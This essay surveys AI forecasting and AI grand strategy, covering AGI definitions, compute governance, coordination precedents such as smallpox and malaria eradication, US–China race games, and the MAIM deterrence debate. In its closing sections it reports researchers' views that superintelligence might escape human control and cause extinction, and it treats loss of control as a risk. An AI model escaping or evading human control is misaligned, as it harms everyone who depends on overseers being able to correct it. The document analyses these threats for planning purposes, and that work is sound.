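# Forecasting AI progress and the case for AI grand strategy

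## The basic ideas in forecasting, strategy and regulation

AI grand strategy is research that tries to develop an overall plan for the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence, including what outcome to aim for, which governments, companies and other bodies would have to act, and in what order. It relies on forecasts of AI progress, because a plan that suits a technology thirty years away may be useless for one that arrives in three. It also overlaps with regulation, because laws and export rules are among the few ways people outside the AI companies can change what those companies build. The field is young and its terms are not yet well defined, so some of its disputes are partly about what words mean.

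### Names for advanced AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic grantmaker, gave the term roughly this sense in 2016. It leaves open how the system works and whether its abilities resemble a person's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred it to older terms because AI might upend society without ever matching human abilities. They also complained that writers use the term loosely. It can mean AI that irreversibly changes one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; AI that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did; or AI that alters the course of civilisation, which is a much larger claim and the one Karnofsky had in mind. The political scientist Allan Dafoe deliberately used a broader definition. Dafoe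 (2018), in *AI Governance*, counted any AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", partly so that researchers would not overlook modest beginnings such as the first steam engines, which he noted would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg suggested the phrase in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that another writer, Gubrud, had already coined it. There is still no universally accepted test for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, splits cognition into ten domains taken from psychology, and adapts human tests to score each one. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5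 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous weakness. Expert surveys often use a standard based on jobs instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual wording as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey that Dafoe cited used a much higher standard, machines better than all humans at all tasks. Dafoe's own definition was less strict in one respect, since an AI that reasons broadly across domains could in principle still reason worse than an adult. Because of these differences, two forecasters may give very different dates for AGI while expecting the same technical progress.

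Superintelligence is easier to define. It means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about national security, defines it in almost the same words.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems or faults in real software for the model to repair. Once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, it is of little use for comparing them. Two other common measures are the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale.

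Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one simple calculation on two numbers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the estimate that the largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

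### Three questions about progress

People often confuse three questions about AI: how capable models are now, how fast their capability is changing, and when AI will reach a specific milestone. Dafoe's agenda separated the corresponding tasks of measuring, modelling and forecasting AI progress, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Tests measure present capability. Estimating the rate of change requires applying the same test to many models over several years. Forecasting the date of a milestone requires both kinds of evidence and a judgement about how much capability the milestone requires, which is often the weakest part of the forecast.

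Dafoe wrote in his agenda that extrapolating a trend in some input works best when the trend can credibly continue and when the input maps onto outcomes that matter. Either condition can fail. He had illustrated the second problem in a 2017 talk, using a curve the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew in 2001. It showed how much calculation a thousand dollars would buy, with a second axis that matched amounts of calculation to the brains of mice and humans. Dafoe added four recent data points and found the curve roughly on track. But this gave almost no indication of when transformative AI would come, because nobody knew how calculations per second mapped onto transformative AI.

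Forecasters usually give the probability that a milestone will be reached by a certain date. Dafoe reported that the median AI researcher in that survey gave about a 10% chance of machines better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two decades. He warned against relying on these figures because nobody had shown that the respondents were well calibrated. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance will happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

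Takeoff speed and AI research automation also matter a great deal to planners. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability, or from modest effects on the world, to something overwhelmingly more powerful. It depends heavily on AI research automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. If each generation of AI sufficiently speeds up work on the next, progress could become self-reinforcing, a possibility called an "intelligence explosion".

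### Grand strategy, and what AI researchers did with it

The phrase "grand strategy" comes from the study of war and statecraft. *What Is Grand Strategy?* (2018), a survey of that literature, finds that nearly every major recent study cites the same two definitions. For the historian Paul Kennedy, grand strategy lies in the capacity of a nation's leaders to combine military and non-military means in the nation's long-term interest. The political scientist Barry Posen defines it as a state's theory of how to "cause" security for itself. The scholar Nina Silove says that a grand strategy is long-term, covers all the instruments of national power, and concerns the most important interests. A short-term American policy towards Bolivia is foreign policy but not grand strategy. The standard example of grand strategy is containment, the American effort to stop the spread of Soviet power after the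 Second World War. Containment was a general principle, which was set out as a detailed plan in a government paper, NSC-68, and put into practice in the Korean War and the defence budgets.

Some scholars try to explain why states have the grand strategies they do, some study the planning process, and some write blueprints they hope a government will adopt. Most AI work so far is of the third kind. One of the survey's criticisms is that scholars have learned little about what separates grand strategies that succeeded from those that failed, which is a concern for work that proposes new ones.

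By 2017 Dafoe was calling for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". He meant the study of humanity's highest interests in an age of transformative AI, the international dynamics that AI would probably set off, and the most promising ways to secure a good future. His version put humanity's interests in place of the nation's. Later writers also changed who carries out the strategy. In game theory, a strategy s_i specifies what agent i does in every situation it might face. *The Missing Piece*, an essay from a series on AI risk, defines a grand strategy for a coalition of n agents as a list of such strategies, (s_1, s_2, …, s_n), chosen so that the coalition achieves what its members could not by each deciding alone. *History's Grandest Projects*, from the same series, notes that scholars mostly reserve the term for states, but extends it to companies, non-profits and mixtures of all three.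 One of its models is the campaign to eradicate smallpox.

Nobody could write out such a list in full for AI, so the definition is best taken as an ideal. It also doesn't account for plans that are good for the coalition as a whole but that one member would gain by breaking. The other members then need verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit.

*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) offers an approach that is easier to use. A plan describes what each relevant kind of actor does, and a playbook is a rule for choosing a plan based on what people have observed about the world. The planner starts by listing actors that someone might be able to influence: AI laboratories, states (especially the United States), standard-setting bodies, suppliers of computing power, and the community that works on AI risk. The planner then works out what each actor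 could do, what it ideally would do, what its incentives are, and how others might get it to act better.

Much of the work on strategy advises a single actor. *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends "restraint" to the United States. The country would invest at home in data, computing power, energy and supply chains, build looser economic partnerships abroad, and worry about Chinese AI only if it threatened the security of the American homeland. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, by Mazarr and Agachi (2025) for the research organisation RAND, draws lessons for the same country from six archetypal strategies. A plan for one country can treat China's actions as circumstances to prepare for, but a plan for many actors has to include what China would do and why it would agree to do it. Hendrycks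 and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They write about national security, but their proposal, a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, depends on how several rival states behave towards one another.

### Estimates and combined models

AI macrostrategy, which is closely related to AI grand strategy, is the study of high-level questions about how to use limited resources to make the transition to advanced AI go well. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay from an online forum, divides it into two kinds of work. Parameter estimates are attempts to forecast one key variable, such as when AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, or how hard it is to align AI systems (get them to pursue the goals people intend). Holistic macrostrategy is the attempt to combine these estimates into a model that can guide action.

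Combining these estimates takes work because the quantities interact, and even a very good estimate of one isn't enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety technique needs ten years of research. Whether to start on it depends on how likely it is that AGI won't arrive before then, whether the technique would suit the kind of system that exists by that time, and what else the same researchers could be doing.

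The essay put great weight on the "last mile" of safety work by whichever developer builds AGI first. In a comment below the essay, a reader pointed out that this seems to assume a very fast takeoff, because in a slower one several groups would probably have comparable systems at once. The author first estimated that takeoff would take a year or two, then withdrew that figure for a median of about three and a half years, with a 90% range from six months to fifteen years. Different takeoff speeds within that range call for quite different plans.

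### Two means of control

Compute governance is the use of control over, or knowledge of, AI chips and data centres to steer AI development. Dafoe listed the main inputs to AI progress as computing power, talent, data, insight and money. Computing power is the most physical of these, since chips can be stopped at a border. Supply is also concentrated. According to the CSIS paper, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have expertise in advanced chips that the United States cannot easily bring within its own borders. A government can exploit this by using export controls to deny chips to a rival or by requiring large data centres to report what they do. Parties to a treaty could use the same knowledge to verify compliance. All of these measures rest on the assumption that the most capable systems need a great many chips.

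Frontier regulation means rules for the companies that develop frontier models. These rules typically require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents, and publish a plan for handling severe risks. Unlike laws about particular uses of AI, such as hiring or driverless cars, they apply to the model and its developer however customers use it. Lawmakers have to define which models are covered, preferably before anyone has seen what a given model can do, so some rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the requirements apply. Strategists disagree about how much frontier regulation they want. For example, Lonergan and Jensen's version of restraint calls for more permissive domestic regulation.

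### How the field grew

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered macrostrategy, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Macrostrategy*, and it was a core subject at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe agreed with a remark that AI strategy was where technical AI safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on it full-time. He said that much of the thinking was not yet public.

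Dafoe's research agenda, published in August 2018 after a first draft the year before, did much to shape the field. It compared the research to building a new city. Research on the "technical landscape" is like finding out the price and strength of steel, research on "AI politics" is like studying the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city, and research on "ideal governance" is like drawing up the master plan. Dafoe's own group was small, at almost a dozen people by his count in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, called the field "in its infancy".

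In a later essay on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe predicted that any attempt to plan the international control of AI many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but would still teach people something. He guessed that around 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the research product itself, in things like trained people, wider expertise and credibility with decision-makers. He also urged researchers to look beyond a single superintelligent agent. AI might arrive as an ecology of many systems, or transform society as steam power and electricity did, and in those cases the people worth advising would extend well beyond the leading laboratories.

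The Oxford institute and its neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute, have since closed. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* says that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, and names the research group Forethought as the clearest example of an organisation devoted to it. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AGI might come about. Think tanks such as RAND and CSIS write mostly for the American government. Specialists now do much of the measuring and forecasting. Epoch AI tracks computing power and capabilities, METR measures time horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and experienced forecasters. Some AI companies have "preparedness" teams that do some of the same work.

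### Where people disagree

Some researchers think the whole system needs to be studied together, because choices about chips, treaties, safety research and law affect one another. Others have already chosen a strategy, such as deterrence between states, and are working out how to carry it out. A more cautious group wants governments and companies to keep several options open until they know more. Still others prefer narrower work on problems that are already apparent, or would postpone the largest questions until the evidence is better and AI tools can help with the reasoning.

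These views differ in values and temperament, but they also rest on different factual beliefs. People disagree about how fast AI capabilities are rising and whether past forecasts have been accurate enough to plan on. They also disagree about how much AI already speeds up AI research, which affects how much time is left for planning. Other disputes concern whether control of chips still limits who can build powerful systems, and what kind of forecast a regulator can safely build into a rule. It is also unclear how often strategy papers change government or company decisions.

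## The case for studying the whole system at once

Funders usually choose between measures against AI risk by estimating what each one would achieve and backing the best. This works if the measures are independent. People who want to study the whole system think many important measures aren't, so ranking them one at a time misses some of the best combinations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30%. A rule that data centres must report large training runs would cut the risk by only 1 percentage point on its own, because without an agreement limiting those runs, there would be nothing for the reports to help enforce. An international limit on training runs would also cut it by only 1 point on its own, because nobody could check who was complying. Together they would cut it by 10 points. Now suppose a funder can afford two projects, and her other options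 are two unrelated pieces of safety research that would each cut the risk by 3 points whatever else happens. If she ranks all four projects separately, she will choose the research and reduce the risk to 24%, when the rule and the limit would have reduced it to 20%. The separate estimates leave out the interaction between the rule and the limit, which is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 points.

### The argument for combining estimates

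The argument in *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* depends on interactions of this kind. In one of its examples, takeoff speed depends on what type of system the first AGI is, and it affects whether safety methods based on human oversight could work. Someone developing those methods therefore needs the forecasters' results in a form that helps in choosing between methods.

The essay's other main premise is that the value of different efforts is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are worth far more than the rest. Its author expects the best interventions to be more than 100 times as effective as the median one, but this figure isn't based on data. Even if it is right, it is mainly a reason to choose carefully. Combined models are needed because efforts interact. If they didn't, people could find the best ones by assessing each separately. Heavy tails also make errors more damaging, because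 when estimates are noisy, the option that looks best among many is often overrated.

The essay applies the same idea to the long-run future. If the first superintelligent systems fix the values that shape everything afterwards, avoiding extinction might secure only a small part of the value that is possible. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. By that standard, a future in which everyone stays on Earth and lives like today's rich would be almost worthless compared with one in which flourishing beings spread much further. A reader who thinks the Earth-bound future would be a great success has less reason to accept this part of the argument.

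To gauge how neglected the work was, the author guessed that hundreds of people worked on alignment and fewer than 20 were mainly building combined models. 80,000 Hours guesses that dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, but that is a broader group, so the two figures don't show that the number has grown. The author had once thought macrostrategy largely intractable, but changed position because the success of larger models made AGI within five to ten years more plausible, and forecasting that far ahead is easier than forecasting twenty years or more. The author concluded, with more than 70% confidence, that extra effort should go to macrostrategy ahead of other alignment work.

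### Clearing up the questions first

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) that some questions policymakers might reasonably ask about AI were still too confused for anyone to answer well. Examples included whether intellectual-property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, and whether a country should have a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents. Flynn thought good answers would first require more "disentanglement research". EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* defines this as untangling ideas in an area whose core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined.

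Flynn saw only three or four policies that looked good regardless: funding safety research, committing to the common good, avoiding arms races and, more tentatively, joint research projects between governments. On most other issues, he wanted people to build their skills and wait. It is hard for people to get a law reversed soon after lobbying for it, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

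Flynn has since marked the post "No longer endorsed" without giving a reason there, so it is evidence of what a well-placed person thought in 2017, not of what he thinks now. Readers raised good objections at the time. One, who claimed an inside view of policymaking in Washington, warned that if strategists held back, less careful people would write the policies and gain the influence. That seems right, since governments adopted export controls and compute thresholds while the strategists were still arguing. Another reader doubted that clever outsiders could reason their way to an understanding of governments and companies. This reader knew the medical establishment well and thought a veteran could quickly refute whatever such outsiders concluded about it.

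*A case for strategy research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) makes a more general argument about existential risks of all kinds. Values research asks what to aim for, strategy research asks how best to achieve a high-level goal, and tactics research asks how to carry out the resulting plan. For example, if a strategy included reducing competition over human-level AI, how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments would be a tactical question. People who don't work out a strategy still act on one, but it is usually an unstated rule such as "if something seems important, persuade influential people of it", which can do harm.

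They proposed that the value of research at each level follows an S-curve. It rises slowly at first, because the problems are messy and the level above is unsettled. It then rises faster as each good result leads to new questions, and flattens once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. They thought researchers should then move down a level. Their rule of thumb was to work at the highest level that is still most sensitive to new information, which they thought was strategy in 2019.

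The curve is plausible, but they didn't fit it to any data, and it is hard to know where on it a field is at a given moment. They also had a stake in the answer, since the article also served as the rationale for their own strategy research organisation, Convergence. One commenter thought this type of research had already found nearly all the "crucial considerations" it reliably could (facts or arguments that radically change the value of pursuing some major goal), such as the realisation that AI might be an existential risk. The commenter invited Convergence to disprove this by producing valuable results within a few years, but neither side said what would count as valuable.

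Short timelines complicate the case for studying the whole system. Rozendal and colleagues conceded that the sooner human-level AI arrives, the better it is to act on a current best guess, because strategy takes time to mature. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* treats short timelines as a point in favour, because they make forecasting easier. AGI in seven years is easier to picture than AGI in thirty, but if it is seven years away, a programme that takes five years to settle its questions leaves only two for acting on the answers. Short timelines therefore favour quick, rough combined models over a patient attempt at a complete one. Some researchers would go further and leave much of the reasoning to later AI systems.

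### Why coordination might not happen by itself

*The Missing Piece* begins by comparing the organisations working on AI risk to computers that each run their own program, with no operating system to divide up the work. It argues that technical researchers develop methods that have no way of being put into use, policy specialists write frameworks with little technical grounding, and nobody deals with some of the questions in between, such as how to oversee deployment. This is believable, but the essay doesn't measure how much work people duplicate or leave undone.

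Its more important claim is that the problem won't fix itself. People can coordinate without explicit agreement when the objective is simple and feedback is clear. In an example from elsewhere in the same series, rival countries and companies avoid collisions in orbit through technical standards and bilateral deals, with no common vision, because each wants to protect its own satellites. AI companies compete for staff and market share, and countries compete for leadership, so their incentives conflict much more. Feedback may also come too late to help if a mistake causes an irreversible disaster.

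The essay's answer is a grand strategy, with instructions for every agent in every scenario. Written out in full, this would be a huge document. Ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether takeoff is fast, give 2^10 = 1,024 scenarios, so five actors would need 5,120 instructions. In practice, the essay proposes a more modest shared framework, developed in public, that ranks the risks, puts actions in order and changes as information comes in. It also describes AMTAIR, a software project that would extract arguments from writing on AI safety and turn them into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with probabilities attached. People who disagree could then compare a policy's expected effects under each of their views.

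Nearly all of this is a way of sharing information, and none of it would bind anyone to a plan.

### One plan or shared information?

Whether shared information is enough depends on people's incentives. Suppose that, in the earlier example, two funders can each afford one project and care only about the total risk. The first can back either the reporting rule or a piece of research worth 3 points. The second can back either the limit on training runs or other research worth 3 points. Let p be the probability, in the first funder's view, that the second will back the limit. If the limit goes ahead, the reporting rule adds 9 points to the 1 the limit would achieve alone. Otherwise it adds 1. Its expected value is therefore 9p + (1 − p), or 1 + 8p, which is more than the research's 3 points whenever p is above one quarter. So the funders need to know about the interaction and have a little confidence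 in each other, and a phone call might be enough for both.

Now suppose each of two rival countries controls one of the measures. Each country values a one-point cut in the risk at $1 billion, and its own measure would cost it $9.5 billion. If both act, each comes out $0.5 billion ahead. But a country that holds back while the other acts gains $1 billion from the one-point cut at no cost, and a country that acts alone loses $8.5 billion. Whatever the other does, each does better by holding back, so neither acts, even though both understand the interaction perfectly. They need an agreement that changes what each gains by cheating, and verification to support it.

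*The Missing Piece* describes AI as a mixture of these situations, "a classic stag hunt with tragedy-of-the-commons characteristics". In a stag hunt, like the funders' problem, each party does best by cooperating if it expects the others to cooperate. In a tragedy of the commons, each party gains by exploiting the others' restraint. The essay's tools suit the stag hunt. Its best evidence on the tragedy of the commons is nuclear policy, where it credits test-ban treaties and verification protocols with stabilising the risks. Those agreements addressed particular problems and were much narrower than a grand strategy.

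There may also be far too many interactions for anyone to find. Twenty measures have 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. BlueDot's *AI safety needs better field-level coordination* describes how one person at the organisation, which teaches AI safety courses, spent over 100 hours in a month on a plan for the whole field. About five major risks led to roughly 25 scenarios, 125 steps at which something could go wrong, and potentially thousands of interventions. Gradual loss of control was especially hard to analyse because it involves several systems failing together, though any one failure would usually be manageable.

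Turning the list into a strategy was harder still. Some measures conflicted, as restricting the release of models that anyone can download and run does with spreading access to AI. Others worked on different timescales or needed incompatible institutions. The resulting strategies tended towards doing generally good things and muddling through. BlueDot had more success after it broke the problem into five milestones and looked for measures that would help with several of them, such as buying time or training more people. The milestones ranged from making AI controllable to reaching a world of abundance in which people still have a purpose.

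I think whole-system research is therefore feasible only if most interactions are small enough to ignore. The useful task would then be to find the few groups of measures that depend heavily on one another, such as limits on training and ways of checking them, and to plan each group together. This is a much smaller task than planning everything together, although someone still has to look across the whole field to find the groups.

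### Smallpox, malaria and containment

*The Missing Piece* cites the eradication of smallpox as one of its main precedents for scattered actors keeping to a coherent strategy. Countries' efforts did interact strongly, because a country that got rid of the disease could catch it again from a neighbour, so each country's effort was worth more if the others made one too. But Cohen (2019) reviewed 118 publications on how the campaign worked in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, and found a collection of national programmes solving their own problems in their own ways. William Foege, an epidemiologist who helped design the campaign's vaccination strategy, described the campaign as "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth".

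The World Health Organization still mattered a lot. After a 1960 conference called on countries to synchronise their campaigns, Brazil and many African countries declined to start one. More countries joined only after dedicated money, often in small amounts, became available from 1967. The organisation also tested vaccines and spread methods that worked. Its advice changed drastically, from vaccinating 80% of each population, to vaccinating everyone, to finding outbreaks and concentrating vaccination there. Many countries resisted this last change despite good evidence for it, so some pressure from the organisation helped. Cohen describes a campaign with a common goal, shared information, a few common standards and a great deal of local freedom.

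The campaign against malaria from 1955 to 1969 was much closer to a single plan. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the campaign's designers assumed that they already had all the knowledge they needed and that they had to prevent local deviations from the central plan. They relied on spraying houses with insecticide, mainly DDT, and international money went only to countries that accepted both the goal and the methods. Malaria retreated, mostly from areas where control programmes already worked well. Elsewhere mosquitoes began to avoid the insecticide or the disease came back, and in 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the short term.

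The comparison is imperfect because smallpox had a highly protective, long-lasting vaccine and malaria had nothing as good. Still, it is a problem for the idea of specifying what everyone should do in every scenario. A complete strategy would have included instructions for dealing with mosquitoes that avoid the spray, but planners can only write instructions for situations they think of. Nájera and colleagues also describe a programme that treated experienced malariologists as a nuisance if they kept adapting the strategy to local conditions.

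Cold War containment offers some support for a shared framework, since it linked American military, economic and diplomatic policy for decades. But officials worked out much of it as they went along. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding western Europe, grew out of a series of practical steps. Containment was also one side's strategy against the other, so it is a poor model for a plan that both the United States and China would have to accept, and arms-control treaties are a better one. The series also draws its precedents mostly from successes, so they don't show how often ambitious common plans fail.

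### What seemed to be coming into focus in 2023

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, from about early 2023, based its case partly on the claim that important facts were becoming clear enough to plan around. Some of those facts can now be checked.

The essay was most accurate about who would lead. It expected AGI to come from one of a handful of developers with enough money for computing power, and named DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Brain and Meta's laboratory FAIR. Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain later in 2023, and by late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But no single developer has a clear lead. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI score roughly the same on its capabilities index. This makes it riskier to build a strategy, as the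 essay did, around the final safety work of whichever developer reaches AGI first.

The essay also described China as increasingly unlikely to reach AGI before the United States, citing short timelines, Chinese political dysfunction and the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises domestic chipmaking. This has held up so far, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an American official who blamed the narrowing gap mainly on distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The author's revised median for the length of takeoff is about three and a half years. If that is right, a country some months behind would have very powerful AI for most of the transition, so a strategy can't leave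 China out just because it is likely to come second.

The essay's least accurate forecast was about what the models would be like. It suggested that language models were perhaps better understood as "simulators" than as agents, and that people might therefore use them for safety research without fully aligning them first. By 2026 companies were running them as agents, alone and in large teams. Models did become useful for safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) found that AI agents could reduce ten measurable failures in small models, with methods that beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But this help came from agents, so the essay's argument that it would be safe no longer applies.

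## Strategies that commit to one course

Some strategists have chosen an outcome and worked backward from it without waiting for a model of the whole system. Three of their proposals differ mainly in how they would keep the United States and China from racing each other to superintelligence. One relies on threats of sabotage, one on the ability to halt AI development everywhere, and one on a treaty that lets development continue slowly. All three must address the possibility that two countries will race even though both would be better off going slowly.

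### The race as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a paper for RAND, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Economic growth is highest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The payoffs below are illustrative, not Root's. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

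| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This works like the earlier example of two rival countries that each refuse to pay for a safety measure. If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging instead of 3 by cooperating, because it keeps its own growth and also holds back a rival. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging instead of 0. China is in the same position, so both countries sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

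Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since players in textbook versions of the game can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. But that threat is much weaker if an early winner might become too powerful to punish.

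Root's last model adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These can make cooperation rational. In the same example, suppose that sabotage by either country pushes both into hurried and secretive development, which raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If each country counts a catastrophe as a loss of 40, this lowers each country's expected payoff by 0.05 × 40 = 2 in every cell except mutual cooperation.

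| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US sabotages** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The United States now does better by cooperating if China cooperates (3 against 2), but still does better by sabotaging if China sabotages (−1 against −2). This makes the game a stag hunt, which has a cooperative equilibrium as well as a bad one, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* explains. If c is the expected shared loss and q is the probability one country assigns to the other cooperating, then with these payoffs cooperating is better whenever q is greater than 1/c. If c is 2, a country needs to think the other is more likely than not to cooperate. If c is 10, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. If c is below 1, cooperating is worse even when the other country is certain to cooperate. Evidence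 that AI is dangerous strengthens the case for cooperating by raising c, and verification does so by raising q.

All this assumes that sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely. If it mainly slowed dangerous projects, it could make everyone safer, and some strategists would base a policy on that possibility.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a world in which no country has a monopoly on superintelligence, terrorists can't get hold of dangerous AI, and nobody loses control of it. Under their strategy, the United States would limit the spread of advanced chips and dangerous capabilities, stay competitive in AI, and deter rivals from making a bid for dominance. They call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power watches the other's AI projects and disables any that looks like a bid for dominance, using anything from covert operations that spoil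 a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Since both powers expect this, neither makes the attempt. Military and intelligence agencies would do most of this, and the two governments wouldn't have to sign an agreement.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims about MAIM that critics have sometimes confused. The descriptive claim is that the United States won't build superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the attempt rather than accept disempowerment, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that people should try to get both countries to advance slowly together under that threat, as the safest likely path. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both claims. But the description could be accurate and the recommendation still bad if living under such threats is likely to end in war.

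Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MAIM would also require AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for a rival state to see what they are doing and interfere. This may be possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

The best-known criticism comes from RAND. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded directly to the proposal, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* has since restated the case and offered an alternative. The critics argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there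 is no obvious point at which to strike. A country that reached superintelligence quickly could also prevent the attack meant to stop it. Each side would be watching the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the nuclear analogy backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each superpower would still have enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. But MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

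Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone endorses the idea, so criticising the doctrine doesn't remove the danger. Quiet interference with a training run is also a far smaller step than a bombing campaign. This makes the threat more credible, but a government would still have to decide, with poor information, when a rival's project had gone too far.

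Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI development, and above all make its data centres and the rest of society harder to damage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one side total dominance. If a large advantage could appear within months, promises of restraint would be much harder to keep. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change the leaders' calculations, but thinks one is unlikely.

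### Building the ability to halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that has moved from technical research towards policy since 2023. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably escape human control and cause human extinction. They describe four broad ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and rate how much of each kind of risk would remain with each response.

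| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would fill in the first column differently.

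The light-touch scenario, in which private companies lead and face little regulation, is the closest to today's world. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how it could last. Governments will probably step in as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies, and companies may release very capable models that terrorists can use. Heavy investment in defensive technology would help less than its supporters hope, because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

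In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. The government would have to stay ahead, keep its models out of the hands of terrorists, avoid a war, align its systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone at home from using the project to seize power. Failure at any of these could be disastrous. The threat-of-sabotage scenario is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is rated better than the national project on loss of control, because it slows AI down, but equally bad on war.

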